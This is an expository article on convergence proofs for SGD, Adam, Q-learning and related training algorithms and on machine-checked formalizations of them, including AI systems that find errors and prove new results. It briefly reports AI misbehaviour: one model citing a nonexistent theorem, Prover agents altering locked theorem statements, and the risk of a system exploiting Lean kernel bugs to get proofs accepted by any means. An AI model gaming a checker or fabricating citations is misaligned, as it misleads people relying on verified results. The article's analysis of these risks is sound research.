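To apply the theorem to SGD, let g_t be the gradient estimate at step t, so that x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t g_t. The loss has to be L-smooth and never fall below some value f_low, but it need not be convex. The estimate has to be correct on average given the record, E[g_t | F_t] = ∇f(x_t), with noise of variance at most σ². We insert the step into the parabola bound from the previous section and average over the new sample. The noise drops out of the term that is linear in g_t, but its variance remains in the quadratic term:

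E[f(x_{t+1}) | F_t] ≤ f(x_t) − η_t(1 − Lη_t/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + Lσ²η_t²/2.

This is the descent inequality with an extra term for the noise. The extra term is proportional to the square of the step size, whereas the progress is roughly proportional to the step size, so with small steps the progress outweighs the extra term unless the gradient is also small.

The inequality has the form the theorem requires, with V_t = f(x_t) − f_low, A_t = 0, B_t = Lσ²η_t²/2 and the progress term as C_t. The B terms have a finite sum because the squared step sizes do. So, almost surely, the loss converges to a finite value and the sum of η_t‖∇f(x_t)‖² is finite. If ‖∇f(x_t)‖² stayed above some positive number ε from some step onwards, this sum would be at least ε times the sum of the remaining step sizes, which is infinite. The gradient must therefore come arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

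Weissmann's version also allows the noise variance to grow with the excess loss, and A_t includes this extra growth. For a strongly convex loss, the same method shows that the parameters almost surely converge to the minimizer. Without convexity, the limit of the loss can differ from run to run and can be high.

The condition on the squares is sufficient but not always necessary. Vajjha and colleagues note that in some situations the algorithm still converges with a schedule that decreases more slowly, and does so faster in practice.

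All these conclusions concern the limit of an infinite run. A user could replace the first million step sizes with arbitrary ones and the theorem would still apply, because neither condition depends on any finite number of steps. The theorem therefore gives no bound on the loss after a million steps, or after any other finite number.

### Rates

A statement about a finite run needs a rate, and taking averages of the same inequality provides one. If no step size exceeds 1/L and the variance is at most σ², Weissmann obtains

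smallest E‖∇f(x_t)‖² among the first T points ≤ (2(f(x₀) − f_low) + Lσ² · Ση_t²)/Ση_t,

with both sums taken over the first T steps. For a constant step size the right-hand side equals 2(f(x₀) − f_low)/(ηT) + Lσ²η, so a longer run shrinks the first part and leaves the second. With η_t = 1/(L√(t + 1)), the whole bound goes to zero at the order of log T/√T. These step sizes violate the condition on the squares, but the bound only requires the squares to add up more slowly than the step sizes themselves. Halving the guaranteed size of the gradient therefore takes roughly sixteen times as many steps, compared with four times without noise.

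For convex losses, Weissmann proves the same order of convergence for a weighted average of the points that SGD visits. The result does not cover the last point, because the loss can now rise from one step to the next. For strongly convex losses and suitable step sizes, the mean squared distance to the minimizer decreases at a rate of 1/t, which is slower than the geometric decrease of plain gradient descent.

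Bounds that hold with high probability cover individual runs as well as the average, but usually for a number of steps fixed in advance, and in practice people often stop when the results look good. A valid guarantee for such a rule has to hold at every step at once. Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, determine how much this costs for smooth convex losses. The best rate for a preset number of steps n is of order 1/√n. They prove that a bound of order h(n)/√n can hold at all steps simultaneously, with any desired probability below one, exactly when the sum

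1/h(2)² + 1/h(4)² + 1/h(8)² + …

is finite. Here h is a growing factor that represents the extra cost. For h(n) = √(log n), the terms shrink like 1/j, so the sum is infinite and no schedule fixed in advance achieves the bound. Raising the power of the logarithm from 1/2 to any larger number makes the sum finite. Their schedule keeps the step size constant between successive powers of two, at a value proportional to 1/(√N · h(N)) for the N steps that begin at step N. Each such block adds an amount proportional to 1/h(N)² to the sum of the squared step sizes, so the condition on h is the old condition on the squares in another form.

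Li, Chen and Wang's paper comes with a Lean formalization, so it is one of the few machine-checked results that give a convergence rate for SGD. The user must know L, the noise level and a bound on the distance to a minimizer before training starts, and large noise values must be very rare.

### From a fixed point to the current parameters

The argument for SGD assumed that E[g_t | F_t] = ∇f(x_t), which means that the estimate is correct on average at the parameters training has reached. Textbooks often make the similar assumption that the estimate is correct on average at each fixed x. This does not imply the assumption used here, because x_t is random and depends on earlier samples.

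Reusing examples can make a program's gradient estimates biased even if they are unbiased at every fixed point. Suppose the data are the numbers 1 and −1, and the loss on an example z is (x − z)²/2. The full loss then has gradient x, and a randomly drawn example gives the estimate x − z, which equals x on average at every fixed x. Now suppose a faulty program starts at x = 0 with step size 0.5 and uses each example for two steps in a row. If it draws z = 1, the first step moves x to 0.5. The second estimate is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, although the true gradient is 0.5. If it draws z = −1, both signs flip, so the second estimate always has the opposite sign to the true gradient.

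*ProofLoom* describes how this gap appeared in the formalization of stochastic mirror descent, a variant of SGD that can replace the usual distance between parameters with another measure. The published assumption is E[G(x, ξ)] = g(x) for each fixed x, where G is the estimate from a sample ξ and g is the true gradient. The published proof then uses this identity at the random point x_t without comment. Lean accepts this step only with a lemma that extends the identity from fixed x to x_t. That lemma is provable only if the formal description of the algorithm specifies how x_t depends on past samples and how the program draws the new sample. If the description omits these details, the omission can go unnoticed until the proof reaches this step.

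Weissmann proves the lemma in full. If the new sample is independent of the record and the record determines x_t, then averaging over the sample gives the same result as averaging with x fixed and then substituting x_t for x. Some averages must also be finite for the statement to make sense. The proof starts with functions that equal 1 on a simple rectangle of values and 0 elsewhere, where independence lets the probabilities multiply. It then extends the result to more complicated sets, weighted sums of such functions, limits of those sums and finally differences.

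A formalizer could avoid all this by assuming the identity at x_t from the start. This is legitimate if the theorem states the assumption, as Li, Chen and Wang's does, but anyone who applies the theorem then has to show that their sampling procedure satisfies it. Silently adding the assumption to the formal version of a theorem that assumed unbiasedness only at fixed points would change the published claim.

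### Dvoretzky's theorem in Coq

According to Vajjha and colleagues, their 2022 work contains the first formal proof of any theorem in stochastic approximation, the general theory of algorithms that search for a target from noisy observations. They chose a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956, because it covers SGD as well as several older methods and some reinforcement learning. It concerns processes of the form

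X_{n+1} = T_n(X₁, …, X_n) + W_n,

where T_n is the intended next value and W_n is noise. The noise must average to zero given the record, and its variances must have a finite sum. The intended move must also satisfy

|T_n − x⋆| ≤ max(α_n, (1 + β_n)|X_n − x⋆| − γ_n)

for a fixed target x⋆ and nonnegative sequences such that α_n goes to zero, the β_n have a finite sum and the γ_n have an infinite sum. In words, each intended move either lands within α_n of the target or gets closer to it by γ_n, apart from a small relative error β_n. The theorem concludes that X_n converges to x⋆ almost surely.

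In the quadratic example, T_n = (1 − η_n)X_n and the noise term is −η_nξ_n, whose variance is η_n². The intended move brings X_n closer to zero by η_n|X_n|, which vanishes as X_n approaches zero, so no positive γ_n works everywhere. Vajjha and colleagues explain how to get around this with a threshold ρ_n that goes to zero slowly. If |X_n| is below ρ_n, the move lands within α_n = ρ_n of zero. Otherwise, it brings X_n closer to zero by at least γ_n = η_nρ_n. For η_n = 1/(n + 1), the choice ρ_n = 1/log(n + 1) shrinks slowly enough that the γ_n have an infinite sum.

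Vajjha and colleagues had to write a library of probability theory before they could prove the theorem, because the existing Coq libraries concentrated on discrete probability or lacked results that the proof needs. They started from events and probability spaces and worked up to expectations, filtrations and the first results on martingales. They first defined conditional expectation for random quantities with finite variance, as the prediction with the smallest mean squared error among those that use only the record. This makes conditional expectation a projection in a Hilbert space, for which a Coq library already existed. They then extended the definition by taking limits. They also had to rebuild Coq's theory of limits to allow sequences with infinite values.

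They followed a short 1959 proof by Derman and Sacks and found that it left unstated an assumption about how the intended value T_n depends on the past. T_n must be either a fixed function of earlier values or a random quantity determined by the past. They proved the theorem under each assumption. In the version where α_n, β_n and γ_n may be random, they also dropped a condition from Dvoretzky's later paper, because the proof never used it.

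The formal theorem covers a single real number X_n, so it does not apply directly to a model with many parameters. It also assumes the same target x⋆ for every intended move, which rules out losses with several separate minima. Like the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, it gives no convergence rate.

### SGD in Lean

The Robbins–Siegmund theorem adapts more easily to large models because V_t is one number no matter how many parameters the model has. GasStationManager's Lean proof of SGD convergence includes a formalization of the theorem. The repository, ArtificialTheorems, keeps the theorem statements in separate files, so a reader can examine the assumptions without reading the proofs.

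Eric Vergo tried to use these results for the digit-recognition network described earlier, hoping they would replace three or four of its seven added axioms. The attempt failed because the two projects required different versions of Lean.

*ProofLoom* also cites Ben Cassie's *sgd-lean* (2026), a separate set of Lean proofs that SGD converges when the noise is bounded. Bounded noise is a stronger assumption than bounded variance. It excludes the Gaussian noise common in textbook examples, since a Gaussian value can be arbitrarily large.

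### Learning from correlated samples

The proofs so far assume that each step uses a fresh sample. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states, takes actions and collects rewards, and its current state affects what it sees next. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proves in Lean that two classic algorithms converge almost surely under these conditions. Zhang formalized them partly because published convergence proofs in this field have contained errors. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on actor-critic algorithms with a major result that was, judging by the erratum, entirely wrong.

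Temporal-difference learning estimates how much future reward to expect from each state by moving the current estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Q-learning does the same for each pair of a state and an action, but assumes that the agent will choose the best-looking action next, so its estimates can approach the values of optimal behaviour. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it sets

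q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η_t(r + d · max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)),

where the discount factor d, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 3 and d = 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.7, and a step size of 0.1 raises the estimate to 2.17.

Neither algorithm is gradient descent on a fixed loss, so the proof needs another quantity to serve as V_t. Zhang uses a squared distance between the current estimates and their target. For temporal-difference learning with a linear model, the ordinary squared distance falls on average. For Q-learning, the largest error over all pairs of states and actions shrinks, but it is not smooth enough for the proof. Zhang replaces it with a p-norm, which is smooth and approaches the largest error as p grows, and shows that a large enough p works.

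The correlation between samples is harder to handle. An agent in one corner of a maze will see that corner again at the next step, so its next update is biased given the history so far. Zhang uses a method from earlier work by Qian and colleagues, which examines the process only at selected times. Over the block of steps between two of these times, the agent's position largely loses its dependence on where it began, while the estimates hardly change because the step sizes are small. If β is the sum of the step sizes in a block, the combined update consists of β times the correct average direction, noise that averages to zero, and a remainder of order β². A special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem then gives convergence at the selected times, and a further estimate covers the steps in between.

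The formal theorems assume finitely many states and actions and a fixed rule for choosing actions. The rule must let the agent reach every state from every other, and the agent's visits must not follow a rigid cycle. For Q-learning, the same must hold for state-action pairs. The step sizes are 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. The Robbins–Monro conditions allow any ν above 1/2 and up to 1, and Zhang attributes the narrower range to the proof technique. With independent samples, Zhang's theorems cover every step-size schedule that satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions.

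Dvoretzky's theorem does not easily lead to the same result. Mark Chevallier, who formalized it in Isabelle in 2024, thought a proof for Q-learning was close. But Q-learning updates a state-action pair only when the agent visits it, so the proof would have to show that, for every pair, the step sizes used on those visits alone sum to infinity. Zhang argues that this is hard to formalize, especially without a formal theory of the agent's random path. An older version of Q-learning avoids the difficulty by counting the visits to each pair separately, but practitioners rarely use it.

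Zhang constructed the space of infinite random paths using a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea that was already in Mathlib. The hardest part was again conditional expectation. If an agent moves according to a table of transition probabilities, the probabilities of its position k steps later come from the k-th power of that table. Formally proving that these can be used to compute the conditional expectation of a later update took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, even though people find it obvious. Another Lean project, FoML, arranged its proofs to avoid conditional expectation altogether.

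Zhang writes in *RL Theory in Lean* that the code follows the structure of Mathlib so that parts of it can move there later. It does not yet include convergence rates, though Zhang expects those for independent samples to follow quickly from the existing inequalities. The Q-learning theorem is about a table with one entry for each state and action, and the temporal-difference theorem is about a linear model, so neither covers a neural network. Zhang expects the framework to need major changes for algorithms whose rule for choosing actions changes during learning, because the distribution of the samples then depends on the parameters. These algorithms include policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models by reinforcement learning.

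## Who writes the proofs now, and what does a checked proof establish?

Errors in published convergence proofs can go unnoticed through peer review and years of use. For example, Kingma and Ba's 2015 paper introducing Adam, now the most popular optimizer for training neural networks, contained an incorrect proof that Adam converges. AI systems have since begun to find such errors by translating published proofs into Lean, and they also prove new theorems about training algorithms. How much a Lean check establishes depends on exactly what Lean checked.

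### The error in the proof for Adam

Like SGD, Adam follows gradient estimates, but it rescales them. It keeps a running average m_t of the estimates g_t and a running average v_t of their squares:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t m_t/√v_t

Each parameter has its own two averages. The constants β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more slowly old gradients lose their influence on the averages.

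Kingma and Ba measured convergence by regret, which is the total loss over a run minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. They claimed that Adam's average regret per step goes to zero. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019; first released in 2018) gave a counterexample in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, with a single parameter x between −1 and 1. In one instance, the losses 3x, −x and −x repeat forever in that order. Each cycle adds up to x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. Gradient descent with step size η moves x left by 3η and then right by 2η in each cycle, so it drifts towards −1.

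Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1 divides each gradient by √v_t, which settles into a cycle of about 2.86, 1.31 and 1.04. The large gradient moves x left by 3/2.86 = 1.05 step sizes, and the two small ones move it right by 0.76 and 0.97. Adam therefore drifts to x = 1, the worst point in the interval, and its regret grows by at least 2 every three steps.

The 2015 proof assumed that the effective step size η_t/√v_t never increases. This is true of SGD with a shrinking step size. In the example, however, the large gradient's effect on v_t decays quickly, and the effective step size nearly triples within each cycle.

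The problem does not depend on setting β₂ to 0.1, which is far below the values people use. Reddi and colleagues ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on losses whose slope was 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and x again went to the worst point. They also proved that a counterexample exists whenever β₁ < √β₂. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used settings in this range. Its theorem covers every pair of β₁ and β₂ below 1, with slopes never larger than 3, and extends to AdamW, Muon and other related optimizers. Adam still fails if the program draws the slopes at random, as SGD draws its examples.

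All these results fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct losses on which Adam fails. Other researchers have shown that if the losses are fixed first, there can be values of β₁ and β₂ for which Adam doesn't fail. The counterexamples refute the general theorem, but they don't imply that Adam failed on any of those language models.

Reddi and colleagues repaired the algorithm instead of the proof. Their variant, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far, so the effective step size cannot rise. In the example, the divisor stays at 2.86, and each cycle moves x left by 0.35 step sizes. Reddi and colleagues proved that AMSGrad's average regret goes to zero if β₁ decreases suitably over time.

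Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that this proof was also flawed because it treats hyperparameters as equal when they are not, and supplied a new proof. The AI system *ProofLoom* also found a gap when it translated the 2018 version into Lean. One step fails if β₁ drops from 0.9 to 0 and then returns to 0.9, which the theorem's conditions allow. The revised version of the paper had already changed the estimate and acknowledged a missing factor.

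### Building the model and the proof together

Someone proving a theorem about an algorithm may find that its formal model (the updates, randomness and assumptions, written in Lean) is incomplete, as with stochastic mirror descent. An easy fix is to add an assumption, but this weakens the theorem.

ProofLoom, which appeared in September 2026, develops the model and the proof together and tries to prevent this. It starts from a published algorithm, theorem and proof. One group of AI agents writes a first Lean model and the theorem statement. An agent called Planner then expands the published proof into intermediate claims, and another, Prover, tries to prove them, building whatever lemmas the Lean libraries lack. During this work the software locks the theorem statement and the model's assumptions, and restores any that Prover changes or deletes. Another agent, Audit, works backwards through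 the Lean code and compares the lemmas used there with the steps of the published proof.

If Planner concludes that the model itself is at fault, an agent called Refactor proposes a revision. Refactor has to record what changes, which passage in the source supports the change, and which proofs it affects. A separate agent, Judge, then reads the cited passage for every new premise and checks whether the source assumes the fact or derives it. If the source derives it, the system has to prove it too. A revision that passes goes to a second, independent review.

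The developers compared ProofLoom with six alternatives on ten algorithms from a textbook by Guanghui Lan and five from research papers. All seven systems used GPT-5.5 and had up to 48 hours per task. A human expert and a language model rated the results from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had produced them, and a second expert settled disagreements. A development that assumed a central step of the proof instead of proving it could get at most 5. ProofLoom averaged 6.3 on the textbook tasks and 6.4 on the papers, against 4.9 and 5.0 for the best alternative, Archon. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 2.8 on both when it worked directly from a prompt.

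ProofLoom had some advantages in this comparison. Its developers had tuned the prompts on a few of the textbook algorithms, and it could draw on a library of lemmas from its earlier work. But it did just as well on the research papers, and when the developers repeated four tasks without the library, the human ratings stayed the same. The library mainly saved computation. Runs without it used 8 to 154 per cent more tokens.

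To measure what Judge and Audit contribute, the developers collected 43 points where a formalization had got stuck and restarted the system from each. The full system found the cause and proposed a faithful repair in 33 cases. Removing Judge reduced this to 29 and increased wrong repairs from one to six. Removing Planner and Audit also reduced it to 29, but wrong repairs stayed at one and more cases remained unresolved.

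In one case, an algorithm stores a gradient for each component of the loss and refreshes one gradient at a time. The published analysis requires every stored gradient to match the point stored with it, which holds throughout the run only if it holds at the start. The full system added this starting condition and proved by induction that they keep matching. Without Judge, the system restricted the theorem in a way the source did not justify.

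ProofLoom has produced 33 developments with 490,693 lines of Lean and no `sorry`, but not every published theorem has a formal proof. For SAPD, an accelerated method from the textbook, Lean accepted bounds that depend on extra premises, and the full published claims remain unproved in Lean.

### Twenty-eight discrepancies

Formalization exposed 28 errors in the sources for 22 of the 33 developments. Later versions of the sources had already corrected three of them. Most are local, such as a lost factor of two in a proof or a formula in the appendix that differs from the one in the main text. These errors usually leave open whether the final theorem is true.

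Some errors would mislead a user. The theorem for PAGE, a method that saves computation by reusing old gradients, allows any step size up to a maximum but calculates the number of steps as if the user had chosen the maximum. For the loss x²/2 starting from x = 1, a randomly chosen point of a 100-step run should have a gradient of size at most 0.1 on average, according to the theorem. With a step size of 0.001, which the theorem allows, the gradient is above 0.9 at every one of those points. MARS, an optimizer for large models that appeared in 2025, shortens long update vectors to length 1, but the proof analyses a version that does not.

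One textbook proof contains a common statistical mistake. The algorithm produces several candidate solutions, estimates the gradient at each and returns the candidate with the smallest estimate. The proof applies an error bound that is valid only for a candidate chosen in advance. Low estimates are more likely than others to be too low, so the selected candidate can violate the bound more often than claimed. In this case, the final guarantee still holds by a different argument.

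The most instructive case concerns sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Its main theorem bounds the loss on new data by the highest training loss within distance ρ of the parameters, plus a correction. The theorem assumes that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to the parameters does not lower the true average loss. The proof, however, uses noise with the smaller standard deviation

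σ = ρ/(√k(1 + √(log(n)/k))),

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. It takes for granted that the assumption also holds at this smaller scale.

*ProofLoom* gives a loss for which it does not:

ℓ(x) = 0.5 − 0.2 cos x + 0.1 cos 2x.

For one parameter at x = 0, with n = 16 and ρ = 2, σ is about 0.75 and the loss without noise is 0.4. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the average of cos x is e^(−s²/2) and the average of cos 2x is e^(−2s²). Noise with s = 2 raises the average loss to 0.473, so the theorem's assumption holds, but noise with s = 0.75 lowers it to 0.382, so the proof's step fails.

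The shape of the loss explains this. The point x = 0 is the top of a small bump between two dips, where the loss falls to 0.35. Small noise mostly lands in the dips, while larger noise often lands beyond them, where the loss rises to 0.8. The example refutes the step but not the theorem, whose conclusion might still hold for another reason. Assuming from the start that noise of size σ does not lower the loss fixes the proof. The gap came to light when Judge flagged this premise as an extra assumption in the Lean theorem.

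### New theorems about training algorithms

AI systems also prove new results. One such system, AutoOPT, produced the two accelerated methods described earlier. Its language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, turned numerically found step sizes into general formulas with convergence proofs. A researcher approved or revised each stage and wrote up the result. According to *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, the language models ran on an ordinary $200-a-month subscription.

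For the first of the two methods, the final theorem reads

‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ ϖ⁴L²‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(N + 1)⁴,

where ϖ ≈ 2.622 is the lemniscate constant, a number from the theory of elliptic integrals that had not appeared in optimization before. If L and the starting distance are both 1, the squared gradient after 99 steps is at most about 0.0000005. The Lean check covers this bound. The claim that no method can improve on the order 1/N⁴ rests on lower bounds that other researchers had already proved.

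Lean code also accompanies the exact rate for SGD that holds at all steps at once. Li, Chen and Wang had to control every possible stopping point in a block of 2^j steps. Bounding the last point instead of an average introduces an error factor of order j, and so does requiring so many bounds to hold together. An inequality from earlier work multiplies these two factors, giving j², while their new inequality adds them, giving only order j. The proof needs the combined factor to become small compared with h², the square of the allowed extra factor. For h(n) = (log n)^0.6, h² grows like j^1.2, which is faster than j but slower than j², so the earlier inequality would have missed part of the achievable range.

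The third result concerns the oldest published example of SGD, an algorithm that Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. At each step, it picks one equation and moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. For instance, if it is at (0, 0) and picks x₁ + x₂ = 2, it moves to (1, 1). If it picks equations at random, the average of all points visited reaches an error ε after on the order of 1/ε steps, however badly conditioned the system is. Nobody knew whether the last point, which is the one people use, does equally well.

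*How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes how Gemini Deep Think and ChatGPT Pro proved that it does. ChatGPT first worked for 93 minutes and replied that it could not resolve the question. Gemini claimed a proof that relied on a "Theorem 4.1" missing from the cited paper, but it had also found a useful reformulation. Let Φ be the operator that describes the average effect of one random step. The result follows if the difference between applying Φ T times and T + 1 times has size at most a constant divided by T. This is easy to prove for a number λ between 0 and 1, because λ^T − λ^(T+1) never exceeds 1/(T + 1). It is much harder for operators, with the measure of size that the problem requires. Dereziński and Dong summarized the idea for ChatGPT, which tested the inequality numerically, reported that it did not follow from Gemini's references,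 and then proved it.

The two researchers verified this proof themselves. A reader of an English proof has to look up a cited theorem to find out that it does not exist, whereas Lean rejects a proof that refers to a missing theorem.

### Does the formal statement match?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains what a reader should check before relying on such code, starting with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. He gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

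No one could prove that version, so people would soon find the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. For example, Zhang and Shum corrected a faulty definition of smoothness that only functions with a constant gradient satisfy. If someone had proved a convergence theorem with that definition before the correction, Lean would have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have had almost no bearing on training.

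The Lean code may also prove a different result from the one in the paper's title. According to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it covered more.

How much a person has to read depends on the definitions behind the statement. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Theorems about gradient descent require much less reading, because Mathlib already contains most of the concepts and the algorithm takes a few lines to define. For elaborate optimizers, the reader also has to check the definitions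 of the sampling, the stored gradients and the rule that selects the output.

The next step is to check that the code compiles, since uncompiled Lean code proves nothing. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Buzzard made no claims about the proof until it compiled on a machine Anthropic provided, with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, because compiling AI-generated code can in principle do harm, such as deleting files.

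### Added axioms and kernel bugs

Proof code that compiles may still depend on added axioms. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a training method that gives a model pairs of related inputs, such as two nearby video frames. The method trains the model to give similar outputs for both inputs, while making its outputs as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution. The paper proves that if independent Gaussian variables generate the data and change between the two inputs in a certain way, the best possible model recovers those variables up to a rotation or reflection.

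The proof compares correlations. Suppose each hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 between the two inputs. A linear function of it also has a correlation of 0.9, while a purely quadratic function has 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.729. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the paired outputs less correlated, so the best model is linear. The theorem describes this optimum and assumes that training reaches it.

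The Lean check covers all the proofs "modulo standard background lemmas axiomatized from the literature", so Lean has confirmed that the theorems follow from those lemmas but has not checked the lemmas. Since the lemmas are standard, the main risk is an error in stating them in Lean. If a condition is missing, the axiom may be false, and Lean may then accept false theorems. A person therefore has to read the added axioms as carefully as the final statement.

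Lean's axiom list shows such additions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean accepted. The axiom list alone would have given a careful reader reason to doubt the proof, because it included an extra axiom from `native_decide`. This tactic runs a calculation outside the kernel, so anyone who accepts the result has to trust the Lean compiler too.

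The list offers no protection if the kernel accepts an invalid step, as it could before the developers fixed the July 2026 bug. Someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a system that has learned to get proofs accepted by any means might search for one. Trail of Bits therefore recommends further work on alternative kernels. A Lean (2026) presentation from June names several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean.

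### The proof people read and the proof Lean checked

A Lean theorem can pass all these tests while the English proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct roots. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

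An AI system that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it can depart from the argument it started with, because success depends only on that acceptance. If the original argument is wrong, the system has to replace it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the English and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. To bound m derivatives of one function, a lemma in the English version uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean lemma needs m + 5. The two versions also bound the pressure by different methods and arrive at different formulas. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code does not confirm the English proof, but not that the English proof is wrong.

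They also argue that no general procedure can guarantee faithful translation. Mathematical text can be ambiguous, and the right reading may depend on whether some object is well defined, which can be an arbitrarily hard computational question. They conclude that resolving such ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will stop. This limit on general procedures does not prevent a competent reader from checking one particular definition of gradient descent.

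The formal theorem still holds. Bastounis and colleagues themselves accept that OpenAI's Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Once the kernel has accepted a proof without added axioms, people need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. They can ignore the proof, even if it is long or differs from the published one.

Following the published proof matters if the purpose is to find errors in the literature. A system that looked for any proof of the SAM theorem might have replaced the faulty step without anyone learning of the error. ProofLoom found the discrepancies because it tried to follow the published arguments. However, it relies on language models to judge whether it has followed them, and its developers warn that repeated misjudgements could move a formal theorem away from its source.

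Fidelity also matters to anyone who takes a number from the English text. For one textbook method, the smallest bound the published proof supports is twice the printed one. The Lean theorem contains the larger bound, which is the one a user can rely on.

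## Do real training runs meet the assumptions of the theorems?

The theorems about gradient descent assume that the loss is L-smooth and the step size is below 2/L, and the strongest ones also assume convexity. The theorems about SGD add conditions on the noise, the sampling and the step sizes. Researchers have measured these properties in neural networks and found that several do not hold in ordinary training, which often succeeds anyway.

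### Smoothness

L-smoothness requires one constant L that bounds the curvature of the loss at all parameter values, and even tiny networks may have no such constant. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a parameter a and then by a parameter b, and the loss for input 1 and target 1 is (ab − 1)²/2. The curvature in the direction of a is b², which is 100 at b = 10 and 10,000 at b = 100, so no L is large enough. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Patel, Zhang and Tian, 2022) proves that smoothness also fails for a simple feed-forward classifier and a simple recurrent one. Both networks also violate a popular weaker condition, which lets the curvature grow with the size of the gradient.

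However, a proof about one run only needs to bound the curvature between the points that the run visits. The largest curvature in any direction at a point is called the sharpness, and it equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the sharpness stayed below 2/η along the whole path, the descent inequality would guarantee that every step lowers the loss.

### The edge of stability

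Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness during training. They computed every gradient from all the training examples, so sampling noise could not affect the results. Their first network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With a very small step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose for most of training but stayed below the threshold of 600. They named this rise progressive sharpening and could not explain it.

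With a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, with growing swings. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 200. The loss often rose from one step to the next but kept falling over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

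The step size determines where the sharpness settles. Cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness start rising again immediately, and it levelled off near 300. The same pattern appeared in eleven small image networks with two different losses, in a Transformer trained on text, and in three standard networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. The sharpness rose much less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy data. With the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification, the sharpness often dropped near the end of training.

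At the edge of stability, a training run does not meet the condition of the descent theorem, so the theorem, though still true, does not guarantee that the loss will fall. For example, with η = 0.01 and a curvature of L = 210, the factor 1 − Lη/2 in the descent inequality equals −0.05, so the inequality allows the loss to rise.

Smaller steps would restore the guarantee but make training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues simulated training one of the standard networks with infinitesimally small steps, the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a step size small enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps. They also tried resetting the step size to 1/sharpness at every step, the value for which the descent inequality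 guarantees the largest decrease. The loss then fell at every step, but training was much slower than with a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

Textbook theory treats L as a known property of the loss and derives a safe step size from it. In these runs, the sharpness along the path depended on the step size, so nobody could have known the relevant L before training.

### Why training does not diverge

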